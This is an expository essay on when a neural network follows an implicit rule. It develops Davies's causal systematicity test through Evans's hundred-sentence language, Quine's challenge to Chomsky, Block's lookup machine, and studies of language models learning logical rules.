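# When a neural network can be said to follow an implicit rule: causal systematicity and the explanation of how networks work

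## Stating a rule, fitting a rule and using a rule

An artificial neural network is a computing system that gets its abilities from training on examples, whereas an ordinary program gets them from written instructions. The network's behaviour can still fit a rule. It follows an *implicit rule* when the rule also describes how the network gets from its inputs to its outputs, even though the rule is not stated anywhere inside it. Philosophers argued about such rules in the 1980s and 1990s, when they compared neural networks with programs that work on explicit symbols, and the question has returned with large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In 1990 the philosopher Martin Davies proposed a test that requires all the cases that fall under the rule to come about through one shared cause inside the system.

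A language model given the words "The Eiffel Tower is in" will very probably continue with "Paris". "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to" leads to the same word, as do many other phrasings. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) works with prompts of this kind. A simple rule fits all these answers: if the prompt asks where the Eiffel Tower is, answer "Paris". But the answers would fit the rule equally well if the model had learned each sentence separately from its training text and produced each answer by an unrelated process. Its answers would then fit the rule without the model using it. Whether a model uses the rule therefore depends on what happens between the prompt and the answer.

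### From the prompt to "Paris"

A neural network consists of simple elements called units, or neurons, which sit in layers. Each unit holds a number, its *activation*. Connections run from the units of one layer to the units of the next, and each connection has a number of its own, its *weight*. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe the basic calculation: a unit multiplies each incoming activation by the weight of its connection, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a fixed function *f*. For incoming activations x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ, the unit's own activation is

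a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

Suppose two units with activations 2 and 1 feed into a third, the weights are 0.5 and −3, and *f* turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The sum is 1 − 3 = −2, so the third unit's activation is 0. If the second unit's activation had been 0, the third unit's would have been 1.

A network computes new activations for every prompt, but its weights stay the same once training is over. During training, an algorithm measures how far the network's output is from the desired output, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this for millions or billions of examples. The developers choose the network's layout and training data, but not the final values of the weights.

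For a language model the desired output is the next *token*, a word or a piece of a word. The model calculates a probability for each possible next token, given the ones before it:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

After "The Eiffel Tower is in", a good model gives "Paris" a high probability. To write a longer text, it adds a token to the end of the sequence and runs the whole calculation again.

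Nearly all current language models have a layout called the *transformer*. Its first step, the embedding layer, replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. At this point a token's vector is the same in every sentence. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, each with two layers. The attention layer updates each token's vector with information from the tokens before it, weighted by relevance in the context. In Millière and Buckner's example, "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention can bring information about "class" into the vector for "it". In the Eiffel Tower prompt, attention can carry information about the tower forward to the last word, "in", where the model makes its prediction. The feed-forward layer (many papers call it the MLP, for multilayer perceptron) then transforms each token's vector separately, using the weighted sums described above.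 After the last block, an output layer turns the vector at the last position into probabilities for the next token.

Usually no single unit in a network stands for the Eiffel Tower, because networks tend to use *distributed representations*, in which a pattern over many units codes each item and each unit helps to code many items. In an invented example, four units have the activations 0.9, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.4 for the Eiffel Tower, and 0.7, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8 for the Brandenburg Gate. All four units are active in both patterns, and an observer who sees only that the second unit has an activation of 0.5 learns very little. The same connections also have to handle both patterns, so generally no single weight can be said to hold the tower's location.

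### Three ways of having a rule

A system has an *explicit rule* if it contains the rule as a statement that it looks up and applies. Budding's example is a question-answering program with the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" in its database. When a user asks for the capital of France, the program retrieves the sentence and answers "Paris" because of it. Expert systems work this way. Cyc's builders, for example, gave it a large store of ready-made statements. A neural network has no such store. Its weights determine how it processes an input, and individual weights do not correspond to individual rules.

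*Conformity* to a rule requires much less. A system conforms if its outputs match what the rule prescribes, whatever produces them. Budding imagines a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly. It conforms to the rule that pointy ears mean cat and floppy ears mean dog. If the cats in the pictures also have slitted pupils and the dogs round ones, it conforms equally to a rule about pupils. Testing the network on a picture of a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils would rule out one of these rules. Budding points out that even the remaining rule only describes behaviour. It doesn't identify anything inside the network that makes the description fit, so it doesn't help anyone change the behaviour by changing the network.

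An *implicit rule* lies between the two. The system stores no statement of the rule, but the causes of its behaviour have the structure that the rule describes, so the rule is more than a summary of the outputs. Davies calls having such a rule "tacit knowledge", and Budding keeps the name. The name invites a dispute about what counts as knowledge, but the question of causes can be settled without resolving that dispute.

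The best-known example of a rule that isn't written down anywhere comes from a chess program. The philosopher Daniel Dennett reported a designer's complaint about a rival's program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful, since an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. But nothing in the program meant "I should get my queen out early". In *Inexplicit Information*, Cummins (1986) asks what could make the remark true of such a program and finds several answers that have little in common.

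One possibility is that the program considers its pieces from the lowest rated to the highest, and considers the queen only if no other piece has an acceptable move. If the program's scoring gives a lot of credit to aggression, it will get to the queen far too soon, even though this order seems to be a way to keep the queen at home. Aggressive moves are hard to make in the opening, so few early moves score well. Another possibility is that the program has poor tactics for controlling the centre of the board, and good opponents respond in a way that leaves the queen as the only protection for the knights. Here much of the cause is outside the program. Cummins compares this to directions to his house that mention only turns and a parked car. They will get a visitor there, but where the visitor ends up depends as much on the streets as on the directions.

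Both programs conform to the rule "queen out early". The first is the better candidate for following it implicitly, because the order in which it searches and how it scores moves bring the queen out early game after game. The second would stop doing so if its opponents played differently.

Cummins considers another program, whose code does contain the instruction to deploy the queen early in the game. He denies that even this program *believes* it should do so. It executes the instruction, much as a rubber band stretches when pulled, but cannot use it as a premise or weigh it against evidence. Budding, by contrast, allows that rules in a program's source code may count as explicit. This matters little for neural networks, since no programmer puts the rule in, but Cummins's distinction between representing a rule and executing it still applies. If training leaves a rule in a network's weights,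 the network executes that rule and has no copy of it to look up.

### Why the answers do not reveal the process

A *how-explanation* explains a system's behaviour by describing the internal process that leads from its inputs to its outputs. In *Do large language models have conceptual knowledge?*, an outline of her research, Budding argues that we need how-explanations to determine what capacities a language model has, because its behaviour alone is not enough evidence.

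The philosopher Ned Block made the general case in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* in 1981 with an imaginary machine. People can type only so much in an hour, and English has a finite number of words, so only a finite number of conversations fit into an hour of typing. Block supposes that a large team of programmers lists every such conversation in which at least one party's contributions are sensible. When somebody types a sentence A, the machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the person replies with C, the machine picks a conversation that begins with A, B and C and types its fourth sentence. It continues this way until the hour is up, and its replies are sensible whatever the person types. Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and he concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends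 partly on how it is produced.

Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that Block's machine lacks intelligence but attributes the lack to its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. That is a serious objection to Block's thesis about intelligence. For the question about rules, we need only the weaker claim that looking up a reply in a list is a different process from working one out, even when both yield the same reply. A small version of Block's machine could list every sentence about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris" beside each. It would conform perfectly to the rule about the tower's location while having a separate entry for each case.

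Language models are not literally machines of this kind. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that they memorise some training text word for word, but also that they produce text not found in their training data and have a limited capacity to memorise. A model may still handle some prompts from memory or by a superficial cue, and this can be hard to notice. Budding recounts a case from image recognition that Lapuschkin and colleagues uncovered in 2019. A network labelled pictures of horses correctly by detecting a watermark that all the horse pictures in its training set carried. The test pictures came from the same collection, so the network's scores did not reveal the problem.

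Knowing how a model was trained is also not enough to tell whether it follows a rule. The training objective shaped the network but does not fully describe what the network does, and two networks might reach the same low error in quite different ways. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the argument that a language model merely predicts tokens, because its training rewarded that, and therefore cannot do anything as sophisticated as following a rule.

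Developers usually have access to every weight inside a network. But as Zednik (2019) explains in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, knowing their values does not amount to knowing how the network works. The weights interact in nonlinear ways, so even somebody who knows them all may be unable to predict what the network will do. Often nobody can tell in advance whether changing one weight will transform the behaviour or make no visible difference. Larger structures that do not correspond to individual weights may explain the behaviour. The main difficulty is that researchers need some idea of what kind of structure would count as an explanation before they can look for one.

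### What, why, how and where

Zednik approaches that difficulty by separating four questions, which he takes from David Marr's 1982 work on explanation in vision science. His running example is a system that estimates the risk of lending money to an applicant. The table lists his answers beside the corresponding ones for the Eiffel Tower prompt.

| Question | What it asks for | The loan system | The Eiffel Tower prompt |
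| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What does the system do? | The function from inputs to outputs | A risk value, say 0.794, for each combination of income, date of birth and address | "Paris" as the likeliest next token |
| Why does it do that? | The regularity in the world that the function tracks | People with certain incomes and histories tend not to repay | The tower is in Paris, and people write that it is |
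| How does it do that? | The intermediate states and steps between input and output | Perhaps a learned category, such as "foolhardy", that combines many facts about the applicant | One process for all prompts about the tower, or a separate one for each |
| Where does that happen? | The physical parts that carry out the steps | The computer's hardware | The same |

The first two questions belong to what Marr called the computational level, the third to the algorithmic level and the fourth to the implementational level. Zednik remarks that one can answer the what- and why-questions by looking out at the system's surroundings, whereas the how- and where-questions require a look inside. (Researchers do speak of "where" a language model stores a fact, but they usually mean a layer of the network, which is a stage in the calculation, and not a chip. Such findings bear on the how-question.)

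Saying that a model conforms to a rule answers the what-question. An answer to the why-question explains why "Paris" is the appropriate output. Neither answer settles how the model produces that output, since a list of memorised sentences could also give the Eiffel Tower's location correctly. An implicit rule is a proposed answer to the how-question, though perhaps only a partial one. Zednik's invented example of a loan system that forms the category "foolhardy" illustrates the level of description such an answer might use. If a system did form such a category, its developers would learn more from finding it and tracing its effect on the risk value than from reading thousands of weights.

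To test whether a model uses the rule about the Eiffel Tower, researchers first have to write down the rule and rival explanations that predict the same answers, such as one memorised reply per sentence. They then have to define a *common cause* of the answers, because any two processes in the same network share something, if only the output layer. A common cause can serve all the prompts about the tower only if something leads the network to process those prompts alike, so the third step is to look for a *shared input property*, a physical property that all inputs with the same meaning have. Researchers can then change the suspected cause and check whether all the answers about the tower change with it while the answers about the Brandenburg Gate stay the same. The result still needs interpretation, since the change may affect most of the tower prompts, miss a few, and disturb some answers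 about other landmarks.

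## Stating the rule and its rivals that give the same outputs

The rule about the Eiffel Tower has other rivals besides a list of memorised sentences. A model might have one process for English prompts and another for French ones, or one for prompts that name the tower and another for prompts that only describe it. All of these produce the same answers. What researchers find inside the model supports the rule only if they would have found something different under a rival, so they need to identify the rivals before they look. This problem first came up in a dispute about grammar, decades before researchers had language models to examine.

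### Chomsky's grammar and Quine's challenge

English speakers can tell that "The dog chased the cat" is a sentence and that "Dog the cat chased the" is not, and they can do this for strings of words they have never met. English has no longest sentence, so nobody can have learned the sentences one at a time. In the 1960s the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that speakers have internalised a grammar, a finite set of rules that generates the sentences of their language and gives each one a structure. Most speakers cannot state these rules, but Chomsky held that the rules are in their minds and that linguists should look for those rules, not just any set that generates the right sentences.

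Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, asks what could make such a claim true. He imagines two grammars of English that generate exactly the same sentences, an old-fashioned one modelled on Latin and a streamlined one by the Danish linguist Otto Jespersen. The boys at one Danish school learn English from the old grammar, the boys at another learn it from Jespersen's, and they all end up sounding alike. Both grammars *fit* all the boys and native speakers too, but each *guides* only the boys who learned it. In Quine's usage, a rule guides people only if they know it and can state it. Chomsky needs something between fitting and guiding in this sense, a grammar that guides native speakers even though they cannot state it.

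Quine accepts that speakers must have some general habit for building sentences, but he finds it obscure to say, as Chomsky does, that they have one of two equivalent grammars and not the other. If every rival to the right grammar were hopelessly complicated, Quine argues, linguists could simply look for the simplest grammar and ignore what is in speakers' heads. Chomsky's claim adds something only if several manageable grammars generate the same sentences, and then speakers' judgements about what is a sentence cannot decide between them.

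Quine's example is a string ABC that one grammar divides into AB and C, and the other into A and BC. For example, "ran up the hill" could consist of "ran up" and "the hill" or of "ran" and "up the hill". Asking speakers which parts are real would not help, because linguists don't know what that question means until they have a test of what counts as a real part. Quine allows that less direct evidence might be enough, such as speakers' readiness to make certain transformations or inferences. Somebody who readily turns "She ran up the hill" into "Up the hill she ran" moves the last three words together, which is some reason to treat them as a unit.

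King's *Quine and Chomsky* reports that most philosophers and linguists seem to think Chomsky dealt with this challenge, and argues against that view. Either way, Quine's demand is reasonable. Anyone who attributes one of two equivalent systems of rules to a speaker should be able to point to something that would be different if the speaker had the other.

### A language of one hundred sentences

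In 1981 the philosopher Gareth Evans met this demand using a very small language. It has ten names, "a" to "j", and ten predicates, "F" to "O". Each sentence is a predicate followed by a name, such as "Fa", so there are 100 sentences. The name "a" stands for John and "b" for Harry, while "F" means "is bald" and "G" means "is happy".

Evans was interested in theories of meaning for this language. Such a theory starts from *axioms*, statements that it takes as given, and allows one to derive the *truth condition* of every sentence, that is, how things must be for the sentence to be true. Theory T1 has 100 axioms, one for each sentence. The axiom for "Fa" is:

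- "Fa" is true if and only if John is bald.

This is already the truth condition, so there is nothing left to derive. Theory T2 has an axiom for each of the twenty words and one more for combining them. Three of its axioms bear on "Fa":

1. "a" denotes John.
2. An object satisfies "F" if and only if it is bald.
3. A sentence made up of a predicate and a name is true if and only if the object that the name denotes satisfies the predicate.

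By axiom 3, "Fa" is true if and only if the object that "a" denotes satisfies "F". By axiom 1, that object is John. By axiom 2, John satisfies "F" if and only if he is bald, so "Fa" is true if and only if John is bald. This result matches the one in T1, and the results for the other 99 sentences also match.

A speaker who understands all 100 sentences therefore fits both theories. A list like T1 is a serious rival in Evans's language, though in English it would never end and nobody could learn it.

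Evans proposed that to use T2 is to have certain dispositions, one for each word. Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, sets out the definition. Someone tacitly knows that "a" denotes John if she has a disposition of the following kind: for any predicate she understands, when she hears it combined with "a", she judges the sentence true if and only if John meets the condition that the predicate expresses. There is a matching definition for predicates. (Evans denied that these dispositions are beliefs.)

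This alone does not separate the theories, since a speaker who had learned the 100 sentences one by one would make the same judgements. So Evans takes "disposition" in what he calls a "full-blooded" sense, to mean an underlying state that causes the judgements. A speaker who uses T1 has 100 such states, one for each sentence, while a speaker who uses T2 has twenty. Two of the twenty help cause her reaction to any given sentence, and each helps cause her reactions to ten sentences.

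The two theories now have different consequences, although they agree about every sentence. The table works them out for a few cases.

| Event | If the speaker uses T1 | If the speaker uses T2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Damage to one state | She loses one sentence | She loses ten, for example all those with "a" |
| Damage to two states | She loses two sentences | She loses nineteen if the states are those for "a" and "F", since both lists of ten include "Fa" |
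| She learns an eleventh name | She has ten new sentences to learn separately | She understands ten new sentences at once |
| She finds out that "a" is really Harry's name | She has to correct ten sentences separately | All ten change together |

Evans pointed to two kinds of evidence that could be gathered without examining the speaker's brain. Learners may understand new sentences once they have met the words in other sentences. And people who lose a sentence through forgetting, disease or injury may also tend to lose every other sentence that shares a word with it. Either finding would favour T2. Ten sentences ("Fa", "Gb" and so on) are enough to contain all twenty words, so a learner who can tell what each word contributes might hear a tenth of the language and understand the rest, which T1 gives no reason to expect.

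Evans thought that a good account of the speaker's nervous system would settle which of the rival rules the speaker follows. Wright objects that the patterns of learning and loss would instead decide which account of the nervous system to accept. Testing for such patterns is easier in practice with neural networks, because researchers can damage a state on purpose and count the outputs that change, as long as they know which counts to expect.

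### Can one axiom make a difference?

T2 has twenty-one axioms, but Evans describes only twenty dispositional states. Wright noticed this gap and thought it damaging. A speaker who has Evans's dispositions for "a" and "F" already understands "Fa", so no separate disposition corresponds to the axiom that combines names and predicates. If the axioms served only to describe dispositions, that axiom would describe nothing, yet nobody can derive anything in T2 without it.

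Davies took up the problem in a 1987 paper on whether a 5% difference can matter. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) explains his comparison with a third theory, T3, which has only twenty axioms because it builds the combining axiom into the axioms for the predicates. Its axiom for "F" could read: a sentence made up of "F" and a name is true if and only if the object that the name denotes is bald. Together with the axiom that "a" denotes John, this yields the truth condition of "Fa" in a single step. Evans's twenty states therefore match the number of axioms in T3, which is one fewer than in T2.

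Whether the difference is real depends on whether the speaker has a further state that plays a part in her understanding of all 100 sentences. Davies suggests looking at how speakers revise their understanding. Suppose the community begins to combine predicates and names in a new way, so that "Fa" now means that John is not bald. If the speaker uses T2, a change to her one state for combining words will reverse her understanding of every sentence. If she uses T3, correcting her axiom for "F" will affect only the ten sentences with "F", and she will go on reading "Ga" in the old way until she corrects her axiom for "G". Loss of understanding is a poorer guide than revision, because a speaker who suddenly stops understanding all 100 sentences may have lost a shared state for combining words or may have gone deaf.

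These comparisons rely on the *mirror constraint*, which requires the causal structure inside the speaker to match the structure of the derivations in the theory. If ten derivations use the same axiom, one state should help to explain why the speaker understands those ten sentences, whereas if they use separate axioms, the speaker's understanding should have separate causes. Heal (1994) called Davies's development of Evans's idea the best account then available of what it is to have tacit knowledge of a theory. Davies's notion of causal systematicity also requires a shared cause.

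### Wright's objections

Wright objects more generally that, even if the evidence shows that one state is at work whenever a speaker understands a sentence with "a", we could keep T1, the plain list, instead of adopting T2. We could add a note to T1 saying that the speaker's understanding of all sentences with "a" depends on a single state. With twenty such notes, T1 would describe both what the speaker understands and how the causes are arranged, without any axiom about what "a" denotes.

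Anyone who makes this objection concedes the point that matters most for implicit rules, since the notes record exactly the shared causes that plain T1 leaves out. Miller replied that a theory that must yield the meanings of sentences to be satisfactory is a theory of meaning, whatever else its axioms are about. But a strange case of Davies's also suggests that the notes leave something out.

*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* describes a speaker who stores the truth conditions of the 100 sentences separately, as in T1, in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells with a row for each name and a column for each predicate. The cells need two kinds of nutrient to keep working, one supplied row by row and the other column by column. If the supply to the first row fails, the speaker loses all ten sentences with "a". Her losses look just like those of a speaker who uses T2, and Wright's note is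 true of her, because her understanding of those ten sentences depends on one supply line. But the supply line has nothing to do with John, since it would feed the cells in the same way whatever they contained.

Davies concludes that a shared cause is not enough if it is insensitive to the information it helps to preserve. Revision again shows this insensitivity, because when this speaker discovers that "Fa" is about Harry, she corrects one cell, and the other nine cells in the row still list John. Similarly, if damaging part of a neural network removes a whole family of answers, that part may have carried the information the answers share, or it may only have helped preserve them.

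According to the 2020 essay, revision may not close the loophole, because someone might invent a similar story in which the revisions also spread for the wrong reason. One could indeed add a device that rewrites the other nine cells whenever one cell changes. But to rewrite them correctly, the device would have to replace John with Harry and leave each predicate unchanged. It would then already do much of what T2's axiom for "a" does, so the case no longer looks like a clear counterexample.

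Wright also finds Evans's definitions circular, because the disposition for "a" involves predicates that the speaker understands and the disposition for "F" involves names that she understands. He grants that this reflects how we ordinarily think about words, since to understand a name is to understand sentences in which it occurs, provided one understands the other words. But he wants to be able to describe a disposition without relying on others whose descriptions rely on it. The circularity is less troubling if the account is about causes, because an investigator could identify the state for "a" as whatever the speaker's reactions to the ten "a" sentences have in common, without first defining what it is to understand "F".

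Wright's last worry is about method. If Evans is right, philosophers need data on how people learn and lose sentences before they can say what the basic parts of a language are. In practice, they have assumed that the parts are roughly those the logician Gottlob Frege proposed.

Wright sketches an alternative, using homing pigeons. When Wright was writing in 1986, nobody knew how pigeons find their way home from unfamiliar places. One could begin, without doing experiments, by writing a computer program that takes in what a pigeon can sense and outputs directions home. Biologists could then find out whether pigeons *embody* the program. A pigeon could do so without having one state for each axiom in the program. Theories of meaning could work the same way, with philosophers supplying a program and scientists checking whether speakers embody it.

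Miller argues that this proposal presupposes the Evans–Davies account, and so cannot replace it, because it relies on the word "embody". T1 and T2 could each serve as a program that gives the right results for the language of 100 sentences. To say that a speaker embodies T2 and not T1, we have to say what about her makes this true, and the obvious candidate is the arrangement of causes that the mirror constraint describes. Wright admits that the notion of embodying information urgently needs clarification. He may be right that states and axioms need not correspond one to one, but there must still be some correspondence, since otherwise a speaker would count as embodying any program with the right outputs.

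### What a model's outputs can settle

Experiments on language models run into the same difficulty. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) describes giving ten models a task that psychologists had earlier given to people. The learner sees small sets of objects that differ in size, colour and shape, decides which objects are "wudsy", and is then shown the correct answers. A hidden rule determines what is wudsy. The rule can be simple, such as "blue or small", or more complicated, such as "same colour as all other objects of the same shape". The models received the objects as text, such as "medium blue rectangle", together with the correct labels for all the earlier sets. The experiment covered 112 rules, with 25 sets of objects for each. Of these rules, 34 need only operators like "and", "or" and "not", while the other 78 involve comparisons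 between objects or words like "all" and "some".

On the 34 simpler rules, OpenAI's GPT-4 correctly labelled 98.7% of the objects in the last quarter, compared with 93.2% for people. When Loo and colleagues asked it to state its rule before labelling each set, it still labelled 93.4% of the late objects correctly, but its final statement was equivalent to the hidden rule in only 44.1% of cases, so high scores did not depend on having the right rule. A symbolic model with built-in logical operators found an equivalent rule in 82.4% of cases.

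More examples could have shown that some of the wrong rules were wrong. When the hidden rule was "circle implies blue", which excludes only circles of other colours, GPT-4 gave "rectangle or triangle". This rule fits 93% of the labels GPT-4 had seen but wrongly excludes blue circles, so a few more blue circles would have revealed the error. In other cases, more examples of the same kind would not help. For "circle and not blue", GPT-4 gave "green or yellow circle". If all objects are blue, green or yellow, these two rules agree on every object, like Quine's two grammars. Only a circle of a new colour, such as purple, could distinguish them.

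GPT-4's labels agreed with its stated rules 96.3% of the time, and Loo and colleagues take this as evidence that both came from a common representation. But GPT-4 wrote the rule first, so the rule was part of the text from which it predicted the labels, and it may just have applied that rule. If so, it was using an explicit rule, and the agreement is little evidence of how it labels objects when nobody asks for a rule. The drop in accuracy from 98.7% to 93.4% gives some reason to suspect that it labels them differently when it isn't asked for one.

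The most telling result, from Google's smaller Gemma 7B model, resembles Evans's evidence from learning. Loo and colleagues trained Gemma further so that its probabilities would match the proportion of people who called each object wudsy. On new lists of objects, it then accounted for 84.8% of the variation in people's answers. A version trained on the correct labels was more accurate but accounted for only 57.6%, so the pattern of mistakes can distinguish learners even when both do well. When the researchers left 20 of the 112 rules out of the training, Gemma matched people on those 20 about as well as when they were included. But the training made almost no difference on two further rules, about whether a shape has the majority or the minority colour, and none of the 112 rules involves majorities or minorities.

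Gemma's learning carried over to new rules made from familiar parts, but not to rules with unfamiliar parts. That is hard to explain if Gemma had learned a separate trick for each rule, as in T1. It suggests that the rules share something inside the model, but doesn't identify what. Loo and colleagues point out that when a model writes "large or blue", its "or" might be the logical "or" or something close to it that works in fewer cases. GPT-4 and Gemma 7B are now old models, but a perfect score from a newer one would leave the same question open. Loo and colleagues expect the best evidence to come from studying the models' internal representations.

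## Deciding what counts as a common cause

All of a language model's answers pass through its output layer, whether they are about the Eiffel Tower or about penguins, so a test for implicit rules has to specify which shared causes count. Davies worked out such a test in papers of 1989 and 1990, and the second, *Knowledge of Rules in Connectionist Networks*, contains the definition that Budding applies to language models. ("Connectionist" was then the usual word for research that used neural networks.)

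Budding illustrates the definition with a toy network that has only two outputs, "Paris" and "Berlin". Its inputs are sentences about sights in the two cities, such as "The Sacré Coeur is located in the city of", and it has learned to complete them all correctly. Suppose someone says that the network produced "Paris" because the sentence was about the Eiffel Tower. This explanation cites what the input represents. One can read Davies's three conditions as a list of what must be true for the explanation to be good.

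### Davies's three conditions

Davies first requires that a system's inputs and outputs have a *semantic description*, meaning that they register or represent something, as a sentence can be about the Eiffel Tower. He doesn't spell out what this takes, and neither does Budding, who thinks that language models meet the condition because words have conventional meanings. Without meanings there would be no pattern to explain. "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to" and "Gustave Eiffel's iron landmark stands in" share almost no words, and they belong together only because both concern the tower's location.

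Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, describes an imaginary case in which the verdict depends on this condition. A woman predicts how other people's hearts will behave by consulting a spare heart she carries. When she learns that a man has climbed three flights of stairs, she gives the spare heart the inputs his heart would be getting and reads off the result, say 120 beats per minute. The spare heart's size, layout and muscle resilience each affect a whole class of her predictions, much as each axiom of a theory of hearts would. Heal argues that, by Davies's account, the woman has tacit knowledge of such a theory. Her own heart has the same structure but doesn't meet Davies's condition, because the blood that enters and leaves it doesn't represent anything.

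Some readers will feel that the spare heart shouldn't count either. Heal considers excluding it by requiring a theory to have a sentence-like form, but she suspects that people would disagree about what that form is and that the brain might not fit anyone's definition. This requirement would be too strict for implicit rules, because it would exclude nearly every neural network before anyone had examined its internal workings.

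The explanation also implies that the network treats this sentence as it treats others about the tower. Davies takes several transitions from input to output that show a common pattern and asks whether the system contains "a component mechanism or processor that operates as a causal common factor" in all of them. If it does, the process is *causally systematic* relative to that pattern. In the toy network, one process would lead from every sentence about the tower to "Paris", and another from every sentence about the Brandenburg Gate to "Berlin". Davies does not require the component to represent anything, and neither does Budding, though she thinks it would be worth finding out whether such components have meanings that people can interpret.

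A physical system can respond only to a sentence's physical features, not directly to what the sentence is about. So Davies requires sentences about the same thing to share an input property that determines how the system processes them. He calls such a property "syntactic", although it has nothing to do with grammar. In the simplest case, one input unit would be active whenever a sentence was about the Eiffel Tower.

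A simple coin sorter meets all three conditions. Coins roll down a slope past a row of holes, each slightly wider than the last, and drop through the first hole that is wide enough. Each coin stands for a sum of money, and so does the label on each tray. All twenty-cent coins drop through the same hole because they are equally wide. The hole is their common cause, and their width is the shared input property. The sorter does not contain the statement "Twenty-cent coins go in the fifth tray" anywhere.

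Budding mentions another way to separate explicit rules from tacit ones, which counts a rule as explicit if someone could in principle describe and interpret it, however much work that takes. By that standard the sorter would have an explicit rule, since anyone can see what the holes do. This would erase the distinction between storing a rule and executing it, which is a good reason to keep asking whether the system looks up a statement.

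### A more exact version

Let R be a rule that is about what inputs and outputs mean, and let P be the set of input-output pairs that fall under it. A system follows R implicitly if it does not consult a stored statement of R and it contains a component C such that:

1. C helps to produce every transition in P.
2. C contributes what R says these transitions have in common.
3. C is not equally involved in transitions outside P.
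4. The inputs in P share a physical property that brings C into play.

Most of this comes from Davies. The requirement on what C contributes spells out his remark that the common explanation should correspond to the common pattern. It also excludes the supply lines in his grid of memory cells, which keep ten stored sentences intact but contribute nothing to their meaning. The comparison with transitions outside P is an addition to his definition, and the test would be far too easy to pass without it.

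The contrast with memorisation depends on the order of "every" and "there is". In a network that has memorised its sentences, each transition has a cause of its own:

for every t in P, there is a C that produces t

An implicit rule requires a single cause that takes part in all of them:

there is a C that, for every t in P, helps to produce t

Whether a system is causally systematic also depends on the choice of pattern P, so it makes no sense to call a network causally systematic without naming a pattern. Suppose the toy network has one component for the Eiffel Tower and another for the Sacré-Cœur. It then follows an implicit rule about each building. It also conforms perfectly to the broader rule "if the sight is in Paris, answer 'Paris'", but it doesn't follow that rule implicitly, because no single component handles both buildings.

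Even Block's conversation machine is causally systematic relative to one pattern. It always types the next sentence of a listed conversation that matches the exchange so far, and the common cause of this pattern is the search procedure it uses for every reply. But the pattern concerns the sentences' positions in a list, not their meanings.

### How large and how separate the cause may be

If the whole network may count as the common cause C, every network passes the test for causal systematicity. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, describe the weights as a network's only form of memory. The weights must therefore hold what a network has learned about the Eiffel Tower, along with everything else it has learned. The comparison with other transitions deals with this problem, as the table shows for an invented network that completes three sentences about the tower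 and three about the Brandenburg Gate.

| What someone changes | Tower answers that change | Gate answers that change | Is it a common cause for the tower rule? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The whole network, or its output layer | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | No, since it is just as involved in the gate answers |
| A state that is active for all tower sentences | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Yes, if it contributes the tower's location |
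| A state that holds one memorised sentence | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | No, since the other two answers don't depend on it |

Davies's word "component" suggests something smaller than the whole system, and Budding gives her toy network different common causes for different sights. Neither makes the comparison an explicit condition.

Comparing the sentences a rule covers with those it doesn't is no help when the rule covers every sentence. In Evans's language, for example, the axiom for combining names and predicates bears on all 100 sentences. An investigator then has to rely on what C contributes, which becomes apparent when a speaker revises her understanding.

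Requiring C to be a separate part that does nothing else would be just as unhelpful. The units of a network usually help to code many items, so almost no network would meet this requirement, and perhaps no brain would either. Whatever enables a model to recognise the Eiffel Tower presumably also helps it to state the tower's height, and it would be odd if this second use disqualified it as a common cause. So C may have other uses, as long as it matters much more to the transitions in P than to most others. That leaves borderline cases, and Davies's definition sets no threshold for them.

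C can also be a fixed combination of units' activations, called a *direction*. Suppose two units have activations 3 and 1. Their sum, 4, leads the network to answer "Paris", while their difference, 2, affects only whether the answer ends with a full stop. Changing the activations to 2 and 0 lowers the sum to 2 but leaves the difference at 2, even though both units have changed. The sum can therefore be a common cause although neither unit is used only for the sum.

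But there have to be limits on what counts as a component. Suppose a network has memorised three sentences about the tower in three separate states. Someone could define C as "at least one of these three states is active". This C is present in every transition in P and in none outside it, but it only groups three separate states under one name. Correcting all three answers would take three separate changes, whereas one change would correct them all if they had a real common cause.

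Philosophers of computation face a similar problem when they ask what makes a physical system carry out a particular computation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins* (2025) starts from David Chalmers's answer that the system must divide into suitable parts whose causal relations match the steps of the computation. It proposes using *causal abstraction* to make this match precise. Roughly, a simple causal description is an abstraction of a detailed one if changing something in the simple description has the same result as making the corresponding change in the detailed one. Much still depends on which parts count as suitable, because someone free to choose any parts could treat the list of three states as a single part. One way to limit this freedom is to require that one change work for all the cases. This requirement fits Davies's reasoning about revision, although he does not state it as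 a condition.

### Systematic thoughts and systematic processes

Davies's "causal systematicity" is easy to confuse with another idea from the same period, the systematicity of thought. *On the Systematicity of Language and Thought* (2004) describes this roughly as the idea that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John or, more generally, that anyone who can think aRb can think bRa. According to *On being systematically connectionist* (1994), Fodor and Pylyshyn challenged connectionists in 1988 to explain this feature of cognition without merely using a network to build a "classical" system, one that works on symbols. By 1994 people had proposed quite a few networks in response, but it was generally unclear whether they met the challenge.

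Systematicity in this sense concerns which thoughts somebody can have, whereas causal systematicity concerns how a system gets from its inputs to its outputs. A system can have either without the other. Evans's speaker who learned 100 sentences one by one understands "Fb" and "Ga" as well as "Fa" and "Gb". What she understands is fully systematic, but her understanding of each sentence has its own cause. In the other direction, a network could process every sentence of the form "John loves ..." through one shared state but be unable to process any sentence in which someone else loves John. It would be causally systematic relative to the pattern of sentences about whom John loves, but not systematic in the first sense, because it could not get from aRb to bRa.
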